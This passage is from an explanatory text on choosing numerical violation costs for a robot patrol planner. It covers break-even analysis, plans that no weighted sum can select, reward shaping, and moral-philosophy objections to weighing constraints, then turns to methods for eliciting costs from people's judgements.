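A and B have equal total costs when c is (14 − 10) ÷ (3 − 1) = 2, and B and C when c is (20 − 14) ÷ (1 − 0) = 6. The planner therefore chooses A when c is below 2, B when it is between 2 and 6, and C when it is above 6. A designer who is sure only that c should be between 3 and 5 doesn't need a more precise value, because B has the lowest total cost throughout that range.

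A and C also have a break-even cost, c = 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3, but it doesn't affect the choice, because at that value both cost 20 and B costs about 17.3. A designer who compared only the fastest plan (A) with the fully compliant one (C) might conclude that c = 4 was enough to prevent every violation, when it leads to plan B and one push. To avoid this kind of mistake, the Catalan study compares each screening programme with the next most effective alternative.

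On a graph with c along the horizontal axis, each plan's total is a straight line whose slope is the plan's number of violations. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (2018) describes the general case, in which the graph of the lowest total is a chain of straight segments, each lying on whichever line is lowest there. Here the chain follows the lines for A, then B, then C, so its slope falls from 3 to 1 to 0.

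The slope can never increase along the chain, so raising c never leads the planner to a plan with more violations. To see why, suppose P is the cheapest plan at some value c, and Q is the cheapest at a higher value c′. Then

t_P + c × v_P ≤ t_Q + c × v_Q

t_Q + c′ × v_Q ≤ t_P + c′ × v_P

Adding the two lines and cancelling the task costs leaves (c′ − c) × (v_Q − v_P) ≤ 0. Since c′ is larger than c, Q cannot have more violations than P. This holds when all violations have the same cost c. If the designer raises only the cost of pushing people, the robot may block more fire exits instead.

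As c rises, each flip lowers the number of violations by at least one, apart from ties, so a planner that starts with a three-violation plan can flip at most three times. *An Algorithm for Linear Parametric Minimum Cycle Mean Problem* (2026) uses the same reasoning to bound how many times a shortest path can change.

A designer doesn't have to list every plan to find these values, which is fortunate because even a small room has a huge number of routes. *Parametric Shortest Paths in a Linearly Interpolated Graph* (2026) gives a method that needs only a program for finding the cheapest route at one setting. Applied to the four patrols, it works as follows:

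1. Run the planner at both ends of the range, say c = 0 and c = 10. It returns A and C.
2. Calculate where their totals are equal, which is at c ≈ 3.3, and run the planner there. It returns B, which is cheaper than both.
3. Do the same for A and B, which are equal at c = 2, and for B and C, which are equal at c = 6. The planner finds nothing cheaper at either value, so both are true break-even costs.

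Five runs of the planner are enough to show how the choice of plan depends on c across its whole range. Any c above 6 guarantees a patrol without violations in this room, but not necessarily in another.

### Why no cost selects plan D

The planner never chooses plan D. D has a lower cost than A only when c is above 3, and a lower cost than B only when c is below 1, so no value of c satisfies both conditions. Yet no other plan is at least as good as D on both violations and time, since D has fewer violations than A and takes less time than B or C.

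Plotting the plans with task cost on the horizontal axis and violations on the vertical axis shows what is wrong. Better plans are further down and to the left. The convex hull of the four points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A, B and C are corners on its lower left edge. D is inside the hull, because the straight line from A to B passes through 12 moves and 2 violations, and D takes 13 moves for the same number of violations.

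All points with the same total cost lie on a straight line, and c determines how steep the line is. Minimising the total means sliding this line down and to the left to the last plan it touches, which is always a corner of the hull, or two corners if they tie. Changing c tilts the line, but at any tilt at least one of A and B has a lower total cost than D, so D is never chosen.

The same conclusion follows from the totals. The average of A's and B's totals is 12 + 2c, and D's total is 13 + 2c, which is always 1 more. The lower of A's and B's totals can't exceed their average, so D never has the lowest total. If D took 11 moves instead of 13, it would be on the other side of the line from A to B, and the planner would choose it for any c between 1 and 3.

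The total-cost formula is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on task cost and c on violations. D illustrates a general limit of such sums, which is that some efficient solutions are not optimal under any weights. *The Bi-objective Electric Autonomous Dial-a-Ride Problem* (2025), a paper on planning shared taxi trips, calls these solutions "non-supported". Every supported solution is optimal for some weights, according to *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025). *ParetoChat* (2026) credits the weighted-sum method to Zadeh in 1963 and warns that it can miss options whenever the choice is among separate alternatives, such as plans.

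### Does it matter that D is missing?

Health economists have a good reason to discard options like D. A health service can give one programme to half its patients and another to the rest. If the mixture achieves more for less money than a third programme, the service has no reason to use the third. Economists call this extended dominance. *Public health impact of catch-up vaccination or additional booster doses*, which models malaria vaccination, leaves options off its efficiency frontier when a combination of two others would provide more benefit with fewer doses.

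A warehouse manager could reason in the same way. If the robot alternates between A and B, it averages 12 moves and 2 violations per patrol, which is better than using D every night. But the robot can follow only one plan each night. If the manager thinks nobody should have to put up with a patrol that pushes people three times, a gentler patrol the next night doesn't help.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) take this second view in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. They trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures is an easy way to get food. In one set of runs, they gave each kill a penalty of 10, multiplied by a weight between 0.1 and 10. At the lowest weight, the penalty was 1 point per kill, but one more kill was worth roughly 2.5 points in the game, so agents still had an incentive to kill.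 They killed at least one creature in 76% of games. The highest weights brought kills close to zero, and the average score fell from 37 to about 31.

Another group of agents received almost no credit for their score in any game where they killed more than one creature. They killed more than one in 0.4% of games, compared with 13.8% for agents trained with the lowest weight. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the lowest-weight agents also killed more creatures on average. A third group, trained to keep the average number of kills below a limit, is a fairer comparison because its score and average kill rate were nearly the same as those of the agents denied credit. This third group killed more than one creature in 1.3% of games. The difference was much larger in a task about overharvesting wood, at 10% against 55%, although one training run there collapsed. Singh and colleagues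 used one game and three runs per setting, but their results show that agents with similar averages can distribute their violations quite differently.

Several methods can make D available. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) describes limiting one quantity and minimising the other. With a limit of two violations, D is the fastest plan left. Jones and Wray's second repair can also select D, although they did not design it for this purpose. If the robot can make at most 13 moves, neither C nor B fits, so the program relaxes the constraint to two people and finds D.

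A designer can also keep a single total but assign a higher cost to any violation after the second. Suppose the first and second violations cost 0.5 each and the third costs 4. The totals are then 15 for A, 14.5 for B, 20 for C and 14 for D, so the planner chooses D. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) notes that such non-linear terms can change which options a sum can reach, but add parameters. Here the designer has to justify three numbers instead of one.

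### Which changes to the costs leave the choice alone

Designers often adjust costs for reasons unrelated to ethics, for example when they change units. Some of these adjustments don't affect the ranking of plans. If a designer multiplies all the costs, including c, by the same positive number, every plan's total is multiplied by that number and the ranking stays the same. The size of c therefore matters only relative to the other costs, and whether a violation cost of 5 is strict or lenient depends on what a move costs.

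Adding the same amount to every action is riskier. Suppose one plan takes three steps at a cost of 1 each and includes a violation that costs 4, while another takes eight steps and has no violations:

| | Three steps and a violation | Eight steps | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8 | With violation |
| All costs doubled | 6 + 8 = 14 | 16 | With violation |
| 0.5 taken off each step | 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 | 4 | Without violation |

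Taking 0.5 off each step reduces the first plan's total by 1.5 and the second's by 4. The break-even cost falls from 5 to 2.5, so a violation cost of 4 is now high enough to prevent the violation. If both plans had the same number of steps, their totals would fall by the same amount and the choice would not change.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) discusses the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises reward instead of minimising cost. In one example, an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If a designer adds 2 points to the reward for every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

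Wilt and Ruml report that search algorithms perform badly when some actions have zero cost, because they have to work through large groups of partial plans with equal costs. A designer might therefore add a small constant to the cost of every action. But even 0.01 per action adds 3 to the cost of a plan with 300 actions, which could decide whether the robot pushes past someone.

Changing the unit of task cost has a similar effect if the designer doesn't also convert c. If each move takes half a second and the designer measures task cost in seconds, the eight steps cost 4 and the three steps cost 1.5. With c still at 4, the choice flips as it did in the table. Converting c from 4 moves to 2 seconds restores the original choice, because the three-step plan then totals 3.5 and the eight-step plan totals 4.

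Adjusting the costs of individual actions doesn't change which plan is chosen if the adjustments add up to the same total for every plan. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 to the cost of entering the loading bay and subtracts 0.5 from the cost of leaving it. Every patrol starts and ends outside the bay, so these adjustments cancel out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general rule, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The designer gives each state a value and adjusts each action by the change in value it produces. Over a whole plan, the adjustments add up to the difference in value between the first and last states, which is the same for every plan if all possible final states have the same value.

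### Repeating the comparison during execution

A comparison made before the robot sets off can become outdated when a worker walks into the corridor or a crate turns out to block the way. When Jones and Wray's robot cannot see the whole room, it plans a route for the part it can see, moves, then stops to plan again. Violations it has already committed do not affect the new choice, because they add the same amount to every plan it could follow next. Moves it has already used can affect the choice because they count towards the limit, so a robot that makes long detours early on may have no moves left to avoid someone near the end.

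Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, built a simulated rescue vehicle that reconsiders its plan while carrying it out. A user assigns it one victim to rescue, but it may come across others on the way. Its utilitarian version scores a situation as follows:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Before each move, if the vehicle has room, the program looks for other victims within five cells. It then scores the situation that would result from driving to one of them and picking that victim up. If this score is higher than the present situation's, the program puts the detour at the front of its task list and rebuilds the rest of the plan.

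Entering a hazard zone is a norm violation, but the formula does little to discourage it. In the main experiment, entering a hazard cell takes 6 units of time and entering a safe one takes 1. Suppose a victim is five moves away and the first four cells are hazardous. The trip takes 4 × 6 + 1 = 25 units of time, and the pickup is worth 50. If each hazard cell counts as one unit of exposure, the formula sets the cost per unit at 1, but the vehicle would turn down the trip only if that cost were above the break-even value of (50 − 25) ÷ 4 = 6.25.

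Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran the vehicle on 1,000 random maps, each with five victims who had to be picked up within 45 units of time. A version that ignored norms and other victims rescued its assigned victim in 72.6% of runs. A version that avoided hazards and made no detours succeeded in 81.3%, because crossing hazard cells took so much time. The utilitarian version had the lowest success rate. When the researchers removed the extra time for hazards, the first version succeeded in every run and the utilitarian one in 63.3%, so detours alone made the utilitarian version miss more than a third of its assigned victims.

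The most successful version, called "dutiful", also avoids hazards, but it detours only if it can still reach its assigned victim in time. In the main experiment, it rescued that victim in 81.2% of runs and saved more people on average than any other version, including the utilitarian one.

The program designed to maximise rescues saved fewer people than the one that put its assignment first, probably because its prediction stops at the moment of pickup. If a detour will cause the assigned victim to die ten moves later, that person is still alive in the predicted situation, so the program counts 50 points for the pickup and nothing for the death. Increasing the penalty for deaths would not correct this. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute the dutiful version's success to its respect for prior commitments, but its check on the assigned victim also makes it predict further ahead than the others.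 A utilitarian program that predicted the rest of the mission would reject many of the same detours, but the experiment did not include such a program.

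## What a violation cost would have to measure

In the easy warehouse layout, the robot goes around people at any violation cost c above 4, so a designer who watches only that layout cannot tell whether c should be 5 or 500. The difference matters when avoiding someone would take 100 extra moves, or when the robot can reach an injured worker in time only by pushing past a healthy one. To choose c for untested situations, the designer has to decide what it should measure.

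### Three things the number could mean

Suppose a warehouse manager has promised several workers that the robot will not drive through their storerooms at night, and one of them has since moved abroad. Breaking the promise to that worker would harm nobody, because the worker will never find out and the robot would disturb nothing in the room.

If c measures expected welfare lost, meaning how much worse off the violation is likely to leave people, then c is zero for this promise, so the robot should take the shortcut even to save a single move.

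If c measures the wrongness of the act itself, c is above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* reports the common-sense view that breaking a promise is wrong even if it would do just as much good as keeping it, and cites the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Someone who agrees might decide that keeping the manager's word is worth 60 moves.

A designer can also treat c as a policy setting and choose the value that gives the best results across all the situations the robot will face. Suppose the robot encounters 100 of these promises a year. Breaking one saves 10 moves in 90 cases and 50 moves in the other 10. Workers discover some of the breaches. They tolerate a few, but if the robot breaks every promise, they stop trusting it and waste time worth 4,000 moves checking up on it. With c at 0, the robot breaks every promise, which saves 1,400 moves but loses the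 company 4,000. With c at 30, it breaks only the ten promises that save the most and gains 500 moves. With c at 60, it keeps them all and gains nothing.

| What c measures | Value of c | Shortcut saves 10 moves | Shortcut saves 50 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare lost through this breach | 0 | Break the promise | Break the promise |
| Wrongness of breaking a promise | 60 | Keep it | Keep it |
| Best setting over the year | 30 | Keep it | Break the promise |

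The best setting for c is any value between 10 and 50, since they all give the same result. This range depends on the building. If a new wall lengthens the detours so that the 90 ordinary shortcuts save 35 moves each, a robot with c at 30 will break every promise, and the designer has to raise c above 35 even though the promises are no more serious than before.

### Why a ranking of wrongs is not enough

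The planner adds c to other numbers, which is legitimate only if those numbers represent more than a ranking. Suppose a designer is sure only that injuring someone is worse than pushing past them, which is worse than breaking a small promise. Costs of 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, and so do costs of 500, 10 and 1. But if the robot must either injure one person or push past two, the injury has the lower total cost under the first set (3 against 4) and a far higher one under the second (500 against 20).

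Numbers that record only an order form an ordinal scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows that averages of such numbers are meaningless. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average for an even chance of 0 and 5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, at 5.

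On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the gaps between numbers also have meaning, but the zero point is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well. An interval scale for whole plans is enough to give the violation cost c a meaning, even though a c of 5 means that a push counts five times as much as a move. This is because c is the gap between the value of a patrol with the push and the value of the same patrol without it, and the cost of a move is a gap too. Changing the zero point or the unit of an interval scale doesn't change the ratio between two gaps.

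It does not guarantee that two pushes are twice as bad as one, which the total-cost formula assumes. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, uses "atomism" for the general assumption that the goodness of a whole equals the sum of the goodness of its parts. He follows G. E. Moore in warning against it, because two things that are good separately may be bad together. Violations can interact too. The two crates that blocked both exits were worse together than the sum of how bad each would have been alone, while a second lie told to keep up the first may add little damage.

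### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how an interval scale can come from a person's preferences. The person compares lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
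- Transitivity: someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into two lotteries does not change which is preferred.

If and only if all four hold, we can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Choosing a zero point and a unit fixes the numbers.

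Take a supervisor who is considering three patrols. Patrol A takes 26 moves and pushes nobody, B takes 26 moves and pushes one person, and C takes 46 moves and pushes nobody. She prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of A and a one-quarter chance of C. If A has a utility of 0 and C a utility of −20, for its 20 extra moves, then:

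u(B) = ¾ × 0 + ¼ × (−20) = −5

The push counts as much as 5 moves, so c is 5. The calculation assumes that 20 extra moves are twenty times as bad as one, which the designer would have to check with further lotteries.

The number describes the supervisor's preferences, which the theorem doesn't require to be moral. A supervisor who enjoys seeing people pushed can satisfy all four conditions, and her c will be negative. The theorem also doesn't make violations additive. It assigns a utility to each patrol as a whole, so a patrol with two pushes might have a utility of −7 or −30.

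It also provides no common unit for different people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and both are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Their utilities match exactly, yet the cities may range from hell to a dream come true for one person and only from quite bad to bad for the other. A utilitarian who wants to add one worker's discomfort to another's loss of time needs a further argument that the units are the same.

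The conditions are open to dispute. People who say they would accept no risk of death for $10 seem to violate continuity, although the same people would cross a street, at some risk of death, to pick up a $10 note. Continuity does exclude lexical priority, which a later section discusses. Independence conflicts with a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same preference each time. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both choices.

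### Duties without fixed weights

Ross had a different reason to doubt that a violation has a cost. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he held that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs and not harming others. On his view, each duty counts in favour of an act, but none has a fixed weight or rank, so a broken promise has no single cost that applies in every case. When duties conflict, a person has to judge the particular case, and no formula can replace that judgement.

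A defender of costs can reply that c may vary with the circumstances. Breaking a promise to meet for coffee can have a lower cost than breaking a promise to look after someone's child, as long as the model distinguishes the two. One of Ross's examples suggests a break-even point. He imagined a case in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for another. He denied that the extra unit justifies breaking the promise, but allowed that a much greater difference would. If he is right, the break-even point must lie somewhere between a difference of 1 unit and a very large one.

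This reply shows only that a number could describe Ross's verdict in a given case. A designer needs to work out the number before making the judgement, and the reply doesn't show that anyone could. There is also a dispute about whether breaking a promise is wrong because broken promises are bad, or the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross later argued that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking a promise is wrong. A designer who agrees can still enter a cost of 60 to record a moral judgement, but can't cite the 60 as the reason for that judgement.

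### Plans that are neither better, worse nor equal

A precise c also assumes that the designer can compare every pair of plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a counterexample from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong too. Raz concluded that the careers are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

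The same test applies to plans. Suppose one patrol breaks a promise, another takes 30 extra moves to keep it, and the designer finds neither better. If the two were equal, c would be exactly 30, and cutting the extra moves to 29 would make keeping the promise the better plan. If the designer still finds neither better at 29 moves, and at 25, then no single value of c is right.

One explanation is that there is a correct c but the designer does not know it. John Broome and others blame vagueness. Just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, there may be no exact number of moves at which the detour stops being worthwhile. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their fields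 are too different for them to be equally creative. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and a sequence of small improvements leads from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could make the comparison impossible, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

If the problem is ignorance, the designer can look for more evidence. If it is vagueness, a range of values may be enough, as with the four patrols, where plan B had the lowest total for every c between 2 and 6. Parity is harder to represent because, given any two ordinary numbers, either they are equal or one is larger. A planner therefore has to treat plans on a par as if they were equally good or one were better. That may do little harm in a single choice, since on Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity it is permissible to prefer either option, but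 the exact total gives a false impression of why the planner chose as it did.

### Adding up costs to different people

Suppose delaying a worker by a minute costs 1 and breaking a worker's arm costs 500. A robot can avoid delaying 600 workers by a minute each if it takes a route on which it will break one worker's arm. That route has the lower total cost, 500 rather than 600. John Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can sensibly accept a painful operation for the sake of a longer life, because the same person has the pain and the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were a single person, and so fails to take the differences between people seriously. In the robot example, one worker has the broken arm, and the 600 others who benefit will not compensate that worker.

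Utilitarians answer that they add up losses because each person matters, and that adding does not treat different people as if they were one person. If a robot can rescue either five people or one, most people think it should rescue the five, and anyone who refuses to add has to explain why in some other way. The utilitarian answer is fairly convincing when the losses are similar, as in the rescue, but less so when many tiny losses add up to more than one terrible one.

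A designer can keep the sum and change what goes into it, for example by making the cost rise steeply with how much a single person has to bear. *Are deontological constraints irrational?* (2011) describes a more radical option that a utilitarian could take from Mill, which is to deny that any number of trivial pleasures, such as those of people watching a football match, can outweigh a serious harm. Doing something similar in the warehouse would mean giving up a fixed cost per delay. The designer might cap the total cost of all one-minute delays at 400, so that it never reaches the 500 for a broken arm, but then delaying 4,000 people would cost no more than delaying 400. A total that keeps rising towards 400 without reaching it avoids this, although the last few thousand delays then add almost nothing.

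### One killing to prevent five

The hardest cases for a violation cost are those where one violation prevents several others of the same kind. In an example from Christopher Howard, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people believe it would be wrong to kill the sixth.

If every killing costs k, whoever commits it, then killing the one costs k and refusing costs 5k. Refusing costs 4k more, so the planner kills for any positive k, and raising the cost of killing only widens the gap. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights", because it minimises rights violations as a utilitarian maximises happiness. He thought rights were instead "side constraints", which an agent may not violate even to reduce the total number of violations.

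The planner can refuse to kill one person to save five if the cost depends on who does the killing. Suppose each death costs d, and a killing by the agent itself costs an additional k. Killing the one then costs d + k and refusing costs 5d, so the planner refuses if k is above 4d. With k set at 10d, it refuses to kill one person to save up to ten, is indifferent at eleven, and kills to save twelve or more. The cost depends on who does the killing if it is attached to the agent's own actions, as in the simplest models of lying, but not if it is attached to a fact in the final state, such as "someone has been killed".

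This solution fails when both options involve killings by the agent. Suppose the agent has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and can stop it only by killing a sixth. Refusing now means five killings by the agent instead of one, so the extra cost favours killing the sixth. Someone who thinks this is wrong too would have to apply the extra cost only to what the agent does now, and not to the deaths its past actions are about to cause. But then c no longer resembles a measure of how bad anything is. A rule prohibiting the act would produce the same behaviour more directly, and a later section covers such rules.

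### Building constraints into the outcomes

Making the cost depend on who acts is an instance of a general strategy called consequentialising. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, proposed treating whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the strategy works for any plausible moral theory. If he is right, even an opponent of utilitarianism could accept that a planner should minimise a total, and would disagree only about what the total should include.

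Counting broken promises as bad is not enough. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. One broken promise is better than two, yet by common sense Abe should keep his. Consequentialisers therefore usually let the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word, while a bystander has no reason to share that preference.

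Brown set out to show that the strategy has limits. He represents a choice by an agent and a finite set of possible outcomes, and a moral theory by a function that selects the permitted ones. A theory counts as consequentialist if a single complete ranking of outcomes exists such that the permitted ones are always those at the top. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

1. The permitted outcomes do not depend on who is choosing.
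2. At least one outcome is always permitted.
3. If x is permitted and y is wrong when both are available, y is never permitted in any other choice that includes x.

Nozick's side constraints do not meet the first condition. Suppose I violate a right in one outcome and you violate one in the other. Each of us ought to choose the outcome in which the other does. Brown considers giving each agent a separate ranking, but objects that there is then no single ranking for everyone to maximise. Many different agent-relative rankings fit the same verdicts, because the verdicts don't depend on how my outcomes compare with yours. The review of Portmore's *Commonsense Consequentialism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises a related worry. Minimising the murders I commit may be neither better overall nor best for me, so it is unclear in what sense the outcome is "better".

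This matters less for a planner than for moral theory. A robot compares only the outcomes of its own choices, so its designer can give it agent-relative costs without working out how they compare with anyone else's. But the designer then can't claim that a lower total means a better state of the world.

A theory with absolute prohibitions can break the second condition, because an agent may find that every option violates somebody's rights. A planner that minimises cost will still return the lowest-cost plan it finds, and the total won't show that every option was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal to rank the outcomes in a circle, so that each is worse than another. Numerical costs can't represent such a ranking, because if A costs less than B and B less than C, then A costs less than C. Dreier responds that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible anyway.

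Brown's example of a theory that breaks the third condition permits any outcome with at least 80% of the highest available welfare. When the options have welfare of 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permitted and 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold drops to 80, so both 100 and 80 are permitted. No fixed costs for these two outcomes can reproduce this, because the one with the lower cost would still have the lower cost whatever the third option was. A designer could program a robot to accept any plan that comes close enough to the best, but that would change the rule for choosing a plan, and the costs would stay the same.

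Even where the strategy succeeds, it may misrepresent why an act is wrong. Howard objects that consequentialisers have to explain the refusal to kill by the agent's preference for clean hands, when the real reason is the value of the person who would die. They can reply that respect for that person makes the preference appropriate. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist the strategy.

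Some philosophers consequentialise for purely practical reasons. Seth Lazar does so because it lets him apply decision theory to a non-consequentialist view when the agent lacks full information. A robot designer can likewise use costs to reproduce a theory's verdicts without claiming that the costs explain them. The designer can then use Brown's three conditions to check which verdicts a fixed set of costs can reproduce.

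### Costs that a utilitarian would not call losses

Even though only welfare counts for a utilitarian, there is still a choice about what c measures, because a standard for judging acts need not be a method for choosing them. Philosophers call the standard a criterion of rightness and the method a decision procedure. Brown gives the example of falling asleep, which people rarely achieve by trying hard. Similarly, an agent that aims directly at the most welfare may produce less of it than one that follows simple rules.

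Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that act-utilitarianism could correctly describe what makes acts right even if people should not use it to make decisions. R. M. Hare developed the idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981), arguing that people should follow fairly simple principles in everyday life and use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Peter Railton (1984) described a "sophisticated consequentialist" who often acts out of love or loyalty without calculating, but would change these habits if they did not lead to good results.

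The distinction allows a utilitarian to set a cost that differs from the welfare lost. Suppose a push does as much harm as 5 moves, but the robot's camera misses half the people. If c is 5, the planner counts only half the harm, so setting c to 10 makes its totals right on average, even though each push does only 5 moves' worth of harm. The same reasoning justifies the cost of 30 for breaking a storeroom promise. The absent worker loses nothing when the robot drives through the room, but the robot does better over the year if it plans as though something were lost.

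By the utilitarian criterion, it is a mistake for the robot to keep a promise when breaking it would be harmless. A designer could add an exception that sets c to zero when the robot classifies a promise as harmless to break. Whether the exception is worthwhile depends on how often the robot is wrong. If one in ten of these promises turns out to matter, and breaking one of those does harm worth 200 moves, then each use of the exception does harm worth 20 moves on average, which is more than the 10 moves an ordinary shortcut saves.

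A designer who treats c as a policy setting still has to measure welfare, by estimating the harm that each setting would do instead of having the robot estimate the harm of each broken promise. The setting of 30 came out ahead only because the designer already had a figure, in the same unit as the robot's moves, for the time that distrustful workers would waste.

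## Eliciting costs from people's judgements

In the storeroom example, the designer already knew the cost, in moves, of the workers' distrust. Usually nobody knows this figure, so the designer has to ask people how bad a violation is and convert their answers into moves. Psychologists, economists and decision analysts have developed several ways of asking, which can give quite different numbers for the same violation.

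### Six ways to ask about a push

Suppose the designer wants a violation cost c for pushing past a worker in the warehouse and asks a supervisor. Her answers are invented to show the arithmetic.

The simplest method is direct rating. The supervisor rates each item from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (the worst thing a patrol robot could do), and she rates a push at 20. To convert this rating into a cost in moves, the designer also asks her to rate an item measured in moves, such as a patrol that takes 10 moves longer than necessary. If she rates that at 40, a push is half as bad, so c is 5.

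This assumes that 0 means "not bad" to her, and that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in badness. It also assumes that a rating does not depend on the rest of the list, which is doubtful. If the list includes crushing someone's foot, she may lower her rating of the push to 5 so that she can rate the crushing higher. Zhong and colleagues' planner relies on ratings of this kind, with users rating ethical features from 1 to 5.

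Magnitude estimation uses a scale with no upper limit. The designer assigns a number to a reference item, such as 10 for ten wasted moves, and asks for other numbers in proportion, so that something three times as bad gets 30. If the supervisor rates a push at 6, then c is 6. She has to judge ratios, which is harder than putting items in order. When a group answers, a few people usually give enormous numbers, so researchers tend to use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. For answers of 2, 6 and 18, the geometric mean is 6, while the ordinary average is 8.7.

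In matching, the designer asks the supervisor directly for the break-even cost, which is the length of detour that is exactly as bad as one push. If the supervisor says 8 moves, c is 8 without any conversion. Many people find it hard to produce such a number without a starting point, and the first number the designer mentions can influence their answer.

In swing weighting, the designer describes a patrol that is bad in every respect, here one that wastes 50 moves and pushes five workers, and asks the supervisor which fault she would remove first. She chooses the wasted moves, so the designer gives that improvement 100 points. She then judges that removing all five pushes is worth 60 points. Five pushes are therefore as bad as 30 wasted moves (60% of 50), so c is 30/5 = 6.

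The supervisor has to pay attention to the amounts. If the bad patrol had ten pushes instead of five, removing them should be worth 120 points. If she still says 60, c falls to 3, although she has not changed her mind about pushing. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes.

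The standard gamble is the procedure behind von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The supervisor in the previous section was indifferent between one certain push and a one-quarter chance of 20 extra moves, which made c equal to 5. The designer finds that probability by offering her a high chance of the long patrol, then a low one, and narrowing the gap until she has no preference. The method assumes that she treats probabilities as stated. If she reacts to a 25% chance as though it were 30%, a push is as bad to her as 0.3 × 20 = 6 extra moves.

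In a paired comparison, the supervisor only has to choose between two plans. The designer shows her a patrol with a push and a patrol with a detour, asks which is better, and repeats this with detours of different lengths. If she accepts a detour of 4 moves but not one of 9, c is somewhere between 4 and 9. With a large group, the designer can look for the length at which opinion divides evenly. If 80% would accept a detour of 3 moves, 50% one of 7 and 20% one of 15, a c of 7 represents the middle of the group.

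The pairs have to include moves. If the designer compares only violations, and 95% of people say that an injury is worse than a push, the injury might be ten times as bad or a thousand times as bad, because the percentage measures how much people agree. A statistical model can turn agreement into distances between items, but the designer still needs comparisons with moves to anchor those distances.

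Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) showed in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* that choosing and matching often give different answers, though they should agree because both are meant to find the point of indifference. In one problem, the first of two road safety programmes would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, while the second would leave 570 and cost $12 million. The safer programme costs about $614,000 more for each casualty it prevents. When people chose between the two, 67% took the safer programme. When others filled in a missing cost to make the programmes equally good, only 4% gave a figure that implied they preferred the safer one.

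People seem to give more weight to the most important consideration when they choose than when they match. If a designer gets c by having a supervisor match, the robot may therefore push past workers in cases where the same supervisor would have chosen the detour when shown the two patrols.

### Crime-severity scales

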